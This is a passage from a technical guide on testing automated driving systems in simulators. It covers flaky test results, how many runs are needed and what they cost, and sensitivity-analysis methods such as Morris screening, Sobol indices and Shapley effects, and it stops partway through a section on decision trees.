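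How often a verdict changes depends heavily on the requirement. For Transfuser, the verdict on staying in lane changed in 40% of tests, but the verdict on keeping a distance from other vehicles changed in only 4%. Amini and colleagues conclude that BeamNG is flakier than CARLA, but they ran each simulator with its own built-in driver, so the drivers may account for part of the difference.

The figure of about a third for CARLA comes from Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin's *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025). They ran 128 benchmark scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, a driving system based on a neural network, and found 40 (31.3%) potentially flaky. None of 200 scenarios was flaky in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with a different driving system. Their later paper, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for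 Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports results from a newer version of CARLA and different scenarios: 96 of 220 scenarios (43.6%) were flaky in CARLA, and 3 of 1,000 in MetaDrive. Since the scenarios had changed too, the higher figure doesn't show that CARLA became less reliable.

These percentages are not directly comparable with those in the table, because Osikowicz and colleagues count a scenario as flaky if the number of violations of any kind differs between runs. By their definition, a scenario that always ends in a crash is flaky if it has one collision in some runs and two in others. The share of scenarios that switched between passing and failing may therefore be lower. But ten runs can also miss unreliable scenarios, since one that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of passing all ten.

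Neither group could fully identify the causes. Amini and colleagues found that the neural networks always gave the same output for the same input, and suspect the simulator or its connection to the driving system. Small differences in timing can change which image the driving system receives, and both simulators add random noise to each camera frame. In their later study, Osikowicz and colleagues compared sensor readings and driving commands step by step. All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three observations, which suggests that the differences usually begin when the simulator sets up the scenario.

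They list several possible reasons. Tasks that run in parallel may finish in a different order each time, rounding errors may build up, and some code may depend on real time instead of simulated time. CARLA is also built on a game engine, whose designers may have put fast graphics ahead of repeatability. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), on shrinking a failing test to its essential parts when results vary, also lists rendering, physics calculations and concurrency.

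Sometimes only the measurement varies. In the older version of CARLA, the ego vehicle drove through a street barrier in every repeat of one scenario, but the number of collisions recorded by the sensor ranged from zero to five.

One of the flakiest scenarios in the later study was a cut-in on a three-lane motorway. In one replay, the other car accelerated past the ego vehicle and cut in ahead of it, and the ego vehicle crashed badly and had to stop. In another, the other car was still behind when it changed lanes, and the ego vehicle recovered from a milder collision. The tester had set the same scenario both times, but the actual gap differed, so it is worth logging along with the setting. The actual number of NPCs is also worth logging, because CARLA doesn't record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it created, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden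 and Interacting Variables* (2025).

### Estimating the noise

A tester can measure the noise by repeating a sample of scenarios before the main experiment. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 random scenarios ten times each. For example, if 20 of the 30 scenarios never end in a violation, 4 always do, and 6 do in five of their ten runs, then 70 of the 300 runs end in a violation. The violation rate is 23.3%, and a yes-or-no outcome with this rate has a variance of 0.233 × 0.767 = 0.179.

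To find how much of this is noise, we estimate the variance within each scenario. If a scenario fails in a share p of its R runs, the estimate is

p(1 − p) × R/(R − 1)

The variance across a scenario's ten runs is zero for the 24 consistent scenarios and 0.25 × 10/9 = 0.278 for each of the other six. The average over all 30 is 0.056, or about 31% of the total variance. The scenario parameters cannot explain this part, because they did not change across a scenario's ten runs, so they can explain at most the other 69%.

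Noise is particularly harmful when a conclusion depends on comparing just two runs. If a scenario fails half the time regardless of the weather, there is a 25% chance that a foggy run will fail and a clear run will pass, which would make fog appear to cause the failure even though it has no effect.

One response is to discard flaky tests, as *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) did with the 1% to 5% of its tests that were flaky. At such rates this may do little harm, but discarding 40% of the tests would probably remove many borderline scenarios, in which a small change to a parameter matters most. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found physically impossible events in only one, in which the streets disappeared. They recommend investigating the rest.

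Keeping only the worst of several repeats also distorts the results. With CARLA's built-in driver, Amini and colleagues counted 611 tests that broke the lane rule at least once in ten runs, compared with 203 when they ran each test once. Keeping the worst result is useful for finding failures, but a scenario that fails in 10% of runs has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten. To find which parameters drive violations, the tester should record the share of each scenario's runs that failed.

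### Telling a 10% violation rate from a 20% one

Suppose a scenario ends in a violation in 10% of runs in clear weather and 20% in fog. With ten runs of each, the foggy version will have more violations only about 62% of the time. The usual formula for the number of runs needed at each setting is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.2, this comes to 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16)/0.01 = 196, so the tester needs about 200 runs per setting, or 400 in total. Smaller differences take far more runs. Telling 10% from 11% would take nearly 15,000 per setting.

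The 200 runs should all repeat the same concrete scenario if the claim is about that scenario. If the claim is about a logical scenario, each run should use a different concrete scenario, because repeating the same few adds little information. In the noise example, where 69% of the variance lies between scenarios, running 20 scenarios ten times each gives only about as much information as 200/(1 + 9 × 0.69) ≈ 28 independent runs.

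A random sample also makes better use of the runs than changing one parameter at a time. If eight yes-or-no parameters vary independently and each is present half the time, the same 400 runs include about 200 with each parameter and 200 without it. Changing one parameter at a time would require 200 runs at the baseline and 200 more for each parameter, or 1,800 in total, and would still miss interactions between parameters.

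### Working out the budget

The total time depends on how long each run takes, which varies widely. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* took about 13 minutes on average, and the longest took over two hours to cover a few minutes of simulated time. Amini and colleagues report averages of 1 to 12 minutes for their five combinations. A short pilot on the tester's own machine therefore gives a better estimate than any published figure.

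A variance-based analysis, which divides the variation in outcomes among the parameters, requires many simulation runs. The standard design starts with two random samples of N scenarios each. For each of the d parameters, it adds another N scenarios by taking one sample and replacing that parameter's values with those from the other. This gives 2N + dN = N(d + 2) runs. With N = 1,000 and d = 8, there are 10,000 runs, which take about 90 days on one machine at 13 minutes each.

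| Purpose | Runs | One machine | 20 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise check, 30 scenarios ten times each | 300 | 2.7 days | 3 hours |
| Telling 10% from 20% | 400 | 3.6 days | 4 hours |
| Covering array, 39 parameters, strength 2 | 993 | 9 days | 11 hours |
| Variance-based analysis, 4 parameters | 6,000 | 54 days | 2.7 days |
| Variance-based analysis, 8 parameters | 10,000 | 90 days | 4.5 days |
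| Covering array, 39 parameters, strength 3 | 34,634 | 313 days | 16 days |
| All combinations of 8 parameters with 5 values | 390,625 | 9.7 years | 176 days |

Repeating all 10,000 runs ten times would take 900 days on one machine. It is usually better to use extra runs for new scenarios and repeat only a sample. Another option is to repeat only the scenarios that seem unreliable. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests, starting from a single run, and cut 10,000 simulations to between 3,631 and 4,420. However, they had to train a separate classifier for each pair of simulator and driving system, using 1,000 tests they had already run ten times each. This training is worthwhile only if the tester will use the same pair for a long time.

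If early screening eliminates four of the eight parameters, the variance-based analysis needs 6,000 runs instead of 10,000. The screening itself takes 200 runs, or less than two days, and in that case saves 36 days. A surrogate model, which is a fast statistical model fitted to a smaller number of runs, can reduce simulation time further but adds its own errors.

Running simulations in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the total computing time, which remains about 2,170 machine-hours for the 10,000 runs. It works best for random samples, covering arrays and variance-based designs, because the tester knows every scenario in advance. A search uses the results of one batch to choose the scenarios for the next, so its batches must run one after another.

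Running several simulations at once on the same machine may also change the results if any part of the simulator depends on real time. The tester should do the noise check on the same machines and under the same load as the main experiment, and mix the parameter settings across machines. If all the foggy runs went to one slow machine, a timing problem there could look like an effect of fog.

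## Sensitivity analysis: dividing the variation in outcomes among parameters

Some runs end in a violation and others do not. In a sensitivity analysis, the tester works out how much of this variation is due to each parameter. Morris screening gives a rough answer from relatively few runs, and is mainly useful for finding parameters that hardly matter. A variance-based analysis takes many more runs and gives each parameter a sensitivity index, which is the share of the variation in the outcome that is due to that parameter, alone or with others. This share depends not only on the driving system but also on how often each parameter value occurs in the tests, and on which outcome the tester measures and when.

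### Morris screening

The statistician Max Morris proposed this method in 1991. It changes one parameter at a time, but from many starting points instead of a single baseline.

1. Rescale each parameter so that its range runs from 0 to 1.
2. Draw a starting scenario at random and run it.
3. Change one parameter by a fixed step, run the new scenario, and divide the change in the outcome by the step. The result is the parameter's elementary effect at that starting point.
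4. Go back to the starting scenario and do the same for each of the other parameters.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 from r starting scenarios. With d parameters, this takes r(d + 1) runs, or 198 for eight parameters and 22 starting points.
6. For each parameter, calculate μ*, the mean size of its elementary effects regardless of sign, and σ, the standard deviation of the signed effects.

A high μ* means the parameter often changes the outcome, or changes it a lot. A high σ means its effect differs from one starting point to another, either because it interacts with other parameters or because equal steps have unequal effects along its range. μ* ignores the sign of each effect because a parameter may cause violations in some scenarios and prevent them in others, and the signed effects could then average out to zero.

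In the cut-in example, a violation counts as 1 and any other run as 0. Changing C alters the outcome in six of the eight combinations, so its μ* is 0.75. Changing G alters it in only two, as does changing F, so each has a μ* of 0.25. All three have a σ of 0.43, because their effect is 1 in some combinations and 0 in others. A yes-or-no parameter that didn't interact with the others would have a σ of 0.

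An example from BMW shows why the starting points need to vary. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety methods behind the company's first system that lets the driver look away from the road, in motorway traffic jams. They consider four factors that might affect the distance at which a sensor detects a vehicle intruding into the lane: its sideways offset (x₁), its angle (x₂), the ego vehicle's speed (x₃) and the rain (x₄). Each factor is −1 at its low setting and +1 at its high setting, and they made up the data from a known formula:

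y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + noise

At low speed (x₃ = −1), the two terms containing the angle cancel out, so a one-at-a-time design with every factor low at the baseline detected no significant effect of the angle in 100 trials. A design with all 16 combinations detected both the angle's effect and its interaction with speed in 96 trials. Morris screening would probably detect the angle's effect too, because about half of its starting points would have high speed, where changing the angle from low to high lowers y by 8.

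Noise in the simulator makes parameters with no effect look influential. If every scenario fails in 10% of runs regardless of its parameters, two runs will have different verdicts 18% of the time. A full step in a parameter that does nothing then gives a μ* of about 0.18, and adding starting points won't reduce it, because μ* ignores the sign of each change. A simple precaution is to include a dummy parameter that the simulator never reads and discard only parameters whose μ* is about as low as the dummy's.

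### First-order and total indices

Morris screening ranks parameters without dividing the variation in outcomes among them, and its values in the cut-in example add up to 1.25. Variance-based indices, often called Sobol indices after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, are shares of the outcome's variance. If Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the violation rate. In the cut-in example, p is 3/8, so the variance is 3/8 × 5/8 = 15/64.

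The first-order index of a parameter Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the violation rate at a given value of Xᵢ, averaged over all the other parameters. The index is high if this rate varies a lot with Xᵢ. The rate is 3/4 with a cut-in and 0 without one. Both are 3/8 away from the overall rate, so their variance is (3/8)² = 9/64. Dividing this by the total variance of Y, 15/64, gives an index of 9/15 = 0.60. The rate is 1/2 with fog and 1/4 without, each 1/8 away from the overall rate, so the variance is 1/64 and fog's index is 1/15, or about 0.07.

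The total index also includes the parameter's interactions:

S_Ti = E[Var(Y | all others)] / Var(Y)

To calculate the total index of Xᵢ, we hold all the other parameters fixed, find the variance in the outcome as Xᵢ varies, average this over the settings of the other parameters, and divide by the outcome's total variance, which is 15/64 here. In the 3/4 of runs with a narrow gap or fog, the outcome depends only on whether there is a cut-in, and the variance is 1/4. In the remaining runs, the cut-in makes no difference. Its total index is therefore (3/4 × 1/4)/(15/64) = 0.80. Fog affects the outcome only in the quarter of runs with a cut-in and a wide gap, so its total index is (1/4 × 1/4)/(15/64) = 0.27.

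| Parameter | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Narrow gap | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Dense fog | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Sum | 0.73 | 1.33 |

Interactions between parameters account for the 27% of the variance that the first-order indices leave unexplained. The total indices add up to more than 1 because they count each interaction once for every parameter involved. For deciding which parameters to drop, the total index is a better guide than the first-order index. Fog, for example, has a first-order index of only 0.07 but is present in two thirds of the violating combinations.

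Neither index shows whether a parameter causes violations or prevents them, so it's worth reporting the violation rate at each setting as well.

### Estimating the indices from simulation runs

With more parameters, the tester can't list every combination, so they estimate the indices from samples. The standard design from the previous section uses two random samples of N scenarios, A and B. Each parameter's mixed sample is a copy of A with that parameter's values taken from B.

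Each run in the mixed sample differs from its partner in A only in the value of Xᵢ, so comparing them gives the total index. The estimate of its numerator is

(1/2N) × Σ (outcome in A − outcome in mixed sample)²

For a yes-or-no outcome, this is half the share of pairs in which the verdict changes. In the cut-in example, redrawing C gives a new value half the time, and the new value changes the verdict in 3/4 of those cases. The verdict therefore changes in 3/8 of pairs, and half of that is the 3/16 calculated above.

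The same run has only the value of Xᵢ in common with its partner in B, and this comparison gives the first-order index:

(1/N) × Σ outcome in B × (outcome in mixed sample − outcome in A)

The formula takes the probability that two runs sharing only Xᵢ both end in a violation and subtracts the probability that two unrelated runs both do. For the cut-in, these probabilities are 1/2 × (3/4)² = 9/32 and (3/8)² = 9/64, so the difference is 9/64, as before.

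With too few runs, these formulas can give impossible values, such as a negative index or a first-order index above the total index. A slightly negative estimate usually means the true value is close to zero, but a very negative one means N is too small. To see how precise the estimates are, the tester can redraw the N rows at random with replacement many times, recalculate the indices each time, and report the range that contains 95% of the results.

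Simulator noise inflates every total index, however many runs are made, because a scenario in A and its partner in the mixed sample may get different verdicts by chance. If noise makes up 31% of the variance, as in the earlier example with 30 repeated scenarios, a parameter with no effect will have a total index of about 0.31. If fixing the random seed makes the simulator's results fully repeatable, using the same seed for all the runs from the same row removes this inflation. CARLA gives different results even with fixed seeds, so testers who use it can include a dummy parameter here too and subtract its total index from the others.

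### How the index depends on the assumed frequencies

For a yes-or-no parameter that is independent of the others, the first-order index has a simple form. If the parameter is present with probability q and adding it changes the violation rate by Δ, then

S = q(1 − q)Δ² / (p(1 − p))

Only Δ describes the effect of changing the parameter, while q(1 − q) depends entirely on how often the tester includes it. If fog occurs in 2% of runs instead of half, and nothing else in the cut-in example changes, the violation rate is 25.5%.

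| | Fog in 50% of runs | Fog in 2% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of adding fog | 25 points | 25 points |
| First-order index of fog | 0.07 | 0.006 |
| First-order index of the gap | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| First-order index of the cut-in | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Total index of fog | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Total index of the gap | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Total index of the cut-in | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Fog is as dangerous as before when it occurs, but its first-order index has fallen by a factor of ten. The gap's index has risen because fog is now so rare that a cut-in seldom leads to a violation unless the gap is narrow. The average effect of narrowing the gap has also risen, from 25 to 49 percentage points.

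A low index can therefore mean that a condition is harmless or that it is rare. An operator looking for the main sources of risk on a route should use realistic frequencies and accept that rare fog will have a low index. A developer checking whether the ADS copes with fog should look at the 25 points instead.

*Scenario-based Parameter Boundary Reduction Approach for Highly Automated Driving Vehicles* (Khatun, Litagin and colleagues, 2023), a study from Kempten in Germany, tested how much the choice of frequencies matters in practice. The researchers simulated an ego vehicle that moves into the left lane of a motorway while another car approaches from behind in that lane, and measured the time to collision. They took the parameter values either from drone recordings of a German motorway or evenly from assumed ranges: 100 to 160 km/h for the ego vehicle, 120 to 160 km/h for the other car,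 a gap of 0 to 80 metres, and a lane change lasting 1 to 3 seconds. They couldn't extract the lane-change duration from the recordings, so the analysis based on recordings has only three parameters. The largest samples had N = 10,000, which required 50,000 runs for three parameters and 60,000 for four. The indices below come from the formula that the researchers found most suitable for large samples.

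| Parameter | Recorded traffic: first-order / total | Assumed ranges: first-order / total |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's speed | 0.17 / 0.76 | 0.15 / 0.86 |
| Other car's speed | 0.24 / 0.81 | 0.10 / 0.83 |
| Gap | 0.01 / 0.002 | 0.04 / 0.0001 |
| Duration of lane change | not available | 0.04 / 0.0001 |

The other car's speed ranks first with recorded traffic, and the ego vehicle's speed ranks first with the assumed ranges. The evidence for this change is weak, although one would expect it. Under the assumed ranges, the estimated first-order index for the gap is 0.04 higher than its estimated total index, which is impossible for the true values, so the estimates contain errors about as large as the differences that decide the ranking. With N = 4,000, the other car's speed also ranks first by total index under the assumed ranges. In both data sets, the two speeds matter mostly in combination,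 which makes sense because the time to collision depends on the difference between them.

The gap's total index near zero means that changing the gap barely affected the time to collision, which is odd because the same study concludes that the lane change is safe only with a gap of 64 to 80 metres. The recorded time to collision may have missed something that matters for collisions, or the simulator may not have applied the gap setting in these runs. When an obviously relevant parameter has an index near zero, it's worth checking a few runs by hand before trusting the result.

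The analysis of recorded traffic also assumes that the parameters are independent. They may not be, since drivers may leave larger gaps at higher speeds. In that case, replacing one column of sample A with values from sample B creates combinations of values that never occurred on the road.

### How the index depends on the scenario and the moment

Even with fixed frequencies, a parameter can be decisive in one situation and irrelevant in another. Hefele's master's thesis, *A Framework for Variance Based Sensitivity Analysis* (Munich, 2023), analysed a model of a human driver that BMW uses in traffic simulations. The outcome was the simulated car's speed at a chosen moment, so the results concern the method and are not direct evidence about violations by an ADS. Because the model has random elements, Hefele repeated each analysis with 20 or 40 different seeds.

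The car always started at 171 km/h, and the driver's preferred speed was between 80 and 160 km/h. On an empty road without a speed limit, the preferred speed had an index of about 1 after 25 seconds, and the other parameters had almost no effect. With a limit of 100 km/h, the amount by which the driver was willing to exceed it, which ranged from 0 to 36 km/h, had a first-order index of about 0.17 and a total index of about 0.27. If we assume that the car ends up at the lower of the preferred speed and the highest speed the driver will tolerate, we can calculate the exact values without a simulator, and they are 0.16 and 0.27.

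In another scenario, the driver came upon a stationary car and had to brake hard. At 15 seconds, just before most drivers began to brake, the preferred speed still explained almost all the variation. Two seconds later, the driver's reaction time had a first-order index near zero but a total index between 0.45 and 0.65, because its effect on speed depended on how fast the car had been going, when the driver saw the obstacle and how hard the driver braked. Using first-order indices alone, an analyst would have wrongly concluded that reaction time hardly mattered in an emergency stop. After 17 seconds, some cars had stopped and others had not yet reached the obstacle, and Hefele considers the indices from then on impossible to interpret. A violation analysis can avoid this problem by measuring the outcome at an event instead of at a fixed time, for example as the speed on impact or the smallest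 distance.

The thesis also has a good example of a badly chosen range. When drivers approached a slower car, Hefele at first let the time they could see ahead vary from 0 to 15 seconds. Some of them were effectively blind and crashed, and the indices varied widely between seeds. With a range of 10 to 20 seconds, the estimates settled down and this parameter had no influence. (Anyone who uses the thesis to plan runs should note that it gives their number as k(N + 2) for k parameters. The standard design takes N(k + 2), which for four parameters and N = 1,024 is 6,144 runs instead of 4,104.)

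Each index is a share of the variance within one logical scenario, so a high index in a harmless scenario may matter less than a low one in a dangerous scenario. Werling and colleagues recommend weighting sensitivities by each scenario's risk, since reducing risk by 10% in the most hazardous scenario can do more good than reducing it by 90% in a harmless one.

They show, again with invented numbers, how such an analysis can lead to a design change. An object partly blocks the lane, and 100,000 simulated samples give a rate of about 1.1 injuries above a certain severity per million hours, roughly ten times the limit for the whole system. Plots of the samples show that the risk depends mostly on the ego vehicle's speed and that more accurate control would hardly reduce it. Lowering the maximum speed would make the system available too rarely, so the engineers in the example look at fleet data.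 They find that the intruding vehicles come from congested neighbouring lanes, and they limit how much faster the ego vehicle may drive than the traffic beside it.

### Surrogate models

To save simulation time, the tester can run fewer simulations, often a few hundred at most, fit a surrogate model to the results, and calculate the indices from the model's predictions, which take almost no time to compute.

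A Gaussian process is a popular choice for this. It assumes that similar scenarios have similar outcomes, and predicts a new scenario's outcome from the runs closest to it. It also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which grows with the distance from the nearest runs. The tester can use these uncertainty estimates to decide where another run would be most informative.

*Scenario Optimisation and Sensitivity Analysis for Safe Automated Driving Using Gaussian Processes* (Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to two scenarios. In the first, an ego vehicle approaches a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and the outcome is the lowest time to collision during the run.

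| Parameter | Range | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's speed | 10 to 50 km/h | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Pedestrian's speed | 2 to 15 km/h | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Distance when the pedestrian steps out | 5 to 40 m | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Sensor range | 10 to 100 m | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Sensor's field of view | 45° to 150° | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.96, which leaves only 4% of the variance for interactions, so by these figures the parameters act almost independently. But in the variance-share column of the same table, the interaction between the two speeds accounts for 54.5% of the variance and the distance for none. Batsch and colleagues suggest that the distance may somehow represent this interaction, but the two sets of figures can't both be right for the same model.

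The paper is also unclear about which runs were used. It mentions 100 evenly spread scenarios in one place, and in others a data set from a search for scenarios with a time to collision near 1.5 seconds. A surrogate trained mostly on near-misses may predict poorly for other scenarios. The low indices of the two sensor parameters are the most believable part of the result, because they appear in both sets of figures.

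In the second scenario, the ego vehicle approaches the end of a traffic jam on a bend, and the outcome is whether it collides. Three parameters vary: the ego vehicle's speed from 40 to 70 km/h, the jam's speed from 5 to 20 km/h, and the radar's opening angle from 10° to 25°. Their first-order indices are 0.31, 0.13 and 0.24, and their total indices are 0.62, 0.41 and 0.54. Interactions matter much more here than in the pedestrian scenario. The sensor's angle does too, probably because a narrow beam can miss a car around a bend. The field of view in the pedestrian scenario never fell below 45°, so its low index doesn't show how much the angle matters for narrower sensors. In this table, too, the separate variance shares give a different order, with the radar angle slightly ahead of the ego vehicle's speed.

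The second scenario also shows that a surrogate's output can vary less than the outcome it stands in for. A yes-or-no outcome with a collision rate of 54% has a variance of about 0.25, but the paper reports a variance of only 0.136 for the surrogate's output. This is probably because the surrogate predicts a probability of collision, which changes gradually where the simulator switches from "no collision" to "collision". If so, the indices divide only about 55% of the variance in the yes-or-no outcome among the parameters.

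Before relying on a surrogate, the tester should check its predictions against simulation runs that were not used to fit it, particularly near the boundary between passing and failing. The uncertainty of the indices should include the surrogate's error. A million surrogate predictions may give a narrow interval even if the surrogate is inaccurate, because extra predictions reduce only the sampling error.

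### Rare violations

A mature ADS may fail only when several unusual conditions coincide. If a violation requires five independent conditions, each with probability 0.1, the violation rate is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000 runs.

If one of the conditions is present, the violation rate rises to one in 10,000, and if it is absent the rate is zero. The variance of these two rates is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.0001², and dividing it by the variance of the outcome, about 0.00001, gives a first-order index of 0.00009. The total index is about 0.9. Knowing that one condition is present barely helps predict whether a run will fail, because the other four must also be present. A tester who looked only at first-order indices would conclude that none of the parameters matters, even though removing any of the five conditions would prevent every violation.

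Total indices also need careful interpretation when a violation is rare and requires every condition on a list. The total index of a condition with probability q is then approximately 1 − q. A condition present in half of all runs therefore has an index of 0.5, and one present in 1% has an index of 0.99, although the violation requires both.

The larger problem is getting enough violations to analyse. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for random sampling: estimating a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ to within about 10% takes 10ʳ⁺² runs. For the five conditions, that is 10 million runs, which would take nearly 250 years on one machine at 13 minutes per run.

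Subset sampling is one way around this. It works towards failures in stages. For instance, it might first find runs in which the vehicles come within 5 metres of each other, then vary these until some come within 2 metres, and so on until some collide. If one run in ten reaches the next stage, five stages of 1,000 runs each may be enough to estimate a violation rate of one in 100,000. The method needs an outcome that measures how close a run came to failing, so it would not help with the five conditions if the outcome were only "violation" or "no violation". It can also miss a group of failures that lies far from the others.

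Once there is a sample of violations, the tester can estimate the indices from it without further runs. Monteiro and colleagues derive a formula that compares how common each parameter value is among failures with how common it is overall. For parameters with separate values, this ratio is the lift described at the start, and the formula becomes

Sᵢ = p/(1 − p) × (mean lift − 1)

Here the mean is over the violating runs, and each run contributes the lift of its own value of Xᵢ. In the cut-in example, two thirds of the violating combinations have fog, with a lift of 4/3, and one third have no fog, with a lift of 2/3. The mean lift is 10/9 and p/(1 − p) is 3/5, so the index is 3/5 × (10/9 − 1) = 0.07, as before. For the five rare conditions, every violation has a lift of 10 for each condition, so each index is 0.00001 × (10 − 1) = 0.00009, also as before. The factor p/(1 − p) is the same for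 every parameter, so an error in the estimated violation rate does not change their ranking.

The formula also works for groups of parameters, and the total index of Xᵢ is 1 minus the index of the group containing all the other parameters. The total index is much harder to estimate because the tester must know how common each combination of the other values is among failures. For continuous parameters, Monteiro and colleagues use part of the failure sample to fit a probability density and the rest to calculate the average. They say the method's main limitation is the lack of information about how good this fit is. Their error bounds cover random scatter in the estimates but not systematic error from a poor fit.

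The violations must also occur in the sample in their natural proportions, so a search log cannot be used. Importance sampling draws dangerous values more often, but it is suitable if the analyst weights each run to correct for this.

### Whether a violation occurs, and how bad it is

The indices so far have described how much each parameter influences whether a violation occurs, over the whole range of scenarios. This is called target sensitivity analysis. The tester may also want to know what makes some violations worse than others, which requires analysing only the runs that failed. This is called conditional sensitivity analysis, and it can rank the parameters in the opposite order from target sensitivity analysis.

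Suppose the impact speed in the cut-in example is 40 km/h in fog and 20 km/h in clear weather. The cut-in has the greatest influence on whether a collision happens. But every collision involves a cut-in, so the cut-in explains none of the differences in impact speed, while fog explains them all. An engineer who wants fewer collisions would therefore start with a different parameter from one who wants milder collisions.

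The gap and the fog are independent over all runs but not among the failed runs, because if a violation happened without fog, the gap must have been narrow. The ordinary indices therefore lose their usual meaning for this subset.

### Dependent parameters and Shapley effects

The same difficulty arises whenever parameters vary together, as fog and time of day do in real weather records. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, explain it with a linear model of two correlated inputs. Part of the output's variance comes from what the inputs have in common. Some of the usual measures count this part twice and others leave it out, while Shapley effects give half of it to each input.

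The method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used it to divide joint earnings among players. Here the parameters are the players and the explained variance is what they earn together. We reveal the parameters one at a time, and note how much each one adds to the share of variance explained so far. A parameter's Shapley effect is its average contribution over all possible orders. (SHAP values apply the same principle to the predictions of a trained classifier.)

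In the cut-in example, where the parameters are independent, the cut-in explains 0.60 of the variance if we reveal it first. It adds 0.67 if we reveal it second, after either the gap or the fog, and 0.80 if we reveal it last. Each position is equally likely, so the average is 0.69. The gap adds 0.07, 0.13 or 0.27 in the same three positions, for an average of 0.16. The average for fog is also 0.16. Apart from rounding, the three effects add up to 1, so they are easier to present as percentages than total indices are.

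The next table covers a case with dependent parameters. As in an earlier variation of the example, the simulator makes the road wet whenever the fog is dense and keeps it dry otherwise. A wet road has no effect on the ADS.

| | Cut-in | Narrow gap | Dense fog | Wet road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Total index | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley effect | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

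The wet road and the fog have equal first-order indices. Their total indices are both zero, because neither parameter adds information once the other is known. A tester who followed the usual advice to drop every parameter with a total index of zero would drop both and miss the effect of fog entirely.

Shapley effects avoid that mistake, but they still assign the harmless wet road as large a share of the variation as the fog. They also rank the gap well above the fog, although the two play identical roles in the rule for violations. These results come from two weaknesses that Monteiro and colleagues list. Shapley effects cannot separate interaction from dependence, and they can assign a positive share to a parameter that has no effect on the outcome.

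The best solution is to vary wetness and fog independently, if the simulator allows it. The wet road's Shapley effect would then fall to zero, and the fog's would return to 0.16. Otherwise, the tester can treat the two as a single "weather" parameter, which would have a first-order index of 0.07 and a total index of 0.27. This avoids attributing the effect to the wrong part of the weather.

Shapley effects also require much more computation as the number of parameters grows, because they depend on the variance explained by every possible group of parameters. Eight parameters form 256 groups, and twenty form more than a million. Analysts therefore average over a random selection of the orders in which parameters can be added. Il Idrissi and colleagues adapted the effects to outcomes that record whether a failure occurs, and Monteiro and colleagues estimate them for more than ten parameters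 using only failure samples.

Even when the parameters are independent, the shares depend on the decision to split each interaction equally. Fog and a cut-in together cause some violations that neither would cause alone, and the method credits half of this joint effect to each. The equal split comes from a rule for dividing earnings fairly among players who are all treated alike, not from any measurement. An operator has no reason to treat fog and cut-ins alike, because it can avoid only the fog. In the original example, a ban on driving in fog would prevent a third of the violations, which the operator could not infer from the fog's share of 0.16.

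## Learning rules and parameter rankings from test results

Sensitivity indices require runs planned for the purpose. Many teams instead have thousands of finished runs from earlier tests and searches. To find which parameters mattered in them, a common approach is to train a classifier to predict from the parameters whether a run will end in a violation, and then examine which parameters it uses. This takes no further simulation, but the parameters that help predict violations in those runs are not always the ones to change to prevent them.

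### From finished runs to a classifier

The analyst makes a table with one row per run, a column for each parameter and a final column for the verdict, "safe" or "violation". They then set aside some rows, often a fifth, fit a classifier to the rest, and check its predictions on the rows set aside.

Accuracy can be misleading when violations are rare. If 2% of runs end in a violation, a classifier that always predicts "safe" is right 98% of the time. Precision (the share of predicted violations that are real) and recall (the share of real violations that the classifier predicts) are more useful.

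The test rows must also differ enough from the training rows. A search log may contain hundreds of small variations of one collision. If these are split between the two sets, the classifier can do well just by recognising that collision, so it's safer to keep all variations of a scenario in the same set.

### Decision trees and rules

A decision tree splits the runs into two groups by the value of one parameter, then splits each group again, until nearly all the runs in a group have the same verdict. To choose a split, many tree-learning programs calculate each group's impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the group's violation rate. The impurity is the chance that two runs drawn at random from the group have different verdicts.

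The eight combinations in the cut-in example have an impurity of 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 0.47. If we split them by whether there is a cut-in, one group has a violation rate of 3/4 and an impurity of 0.375, and the other has no violations and an impurity of 0. The average falls to 0.19. Splitting by fog only lowers it to 0.44, so the tree starts with the cut-in. (The two splits remove 60% and 7% of the impurity, which are the first-order indices of the cut-in and the fog.)

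The program must then split the cut-in runs by either the gap or the fog. The two are equally good, so the choice is arbitrary. If it picks the gap, the finished tree contains two rules for violations:

- a cut-in with a narrow gap
- a cut-in with a wide gap and dense fog

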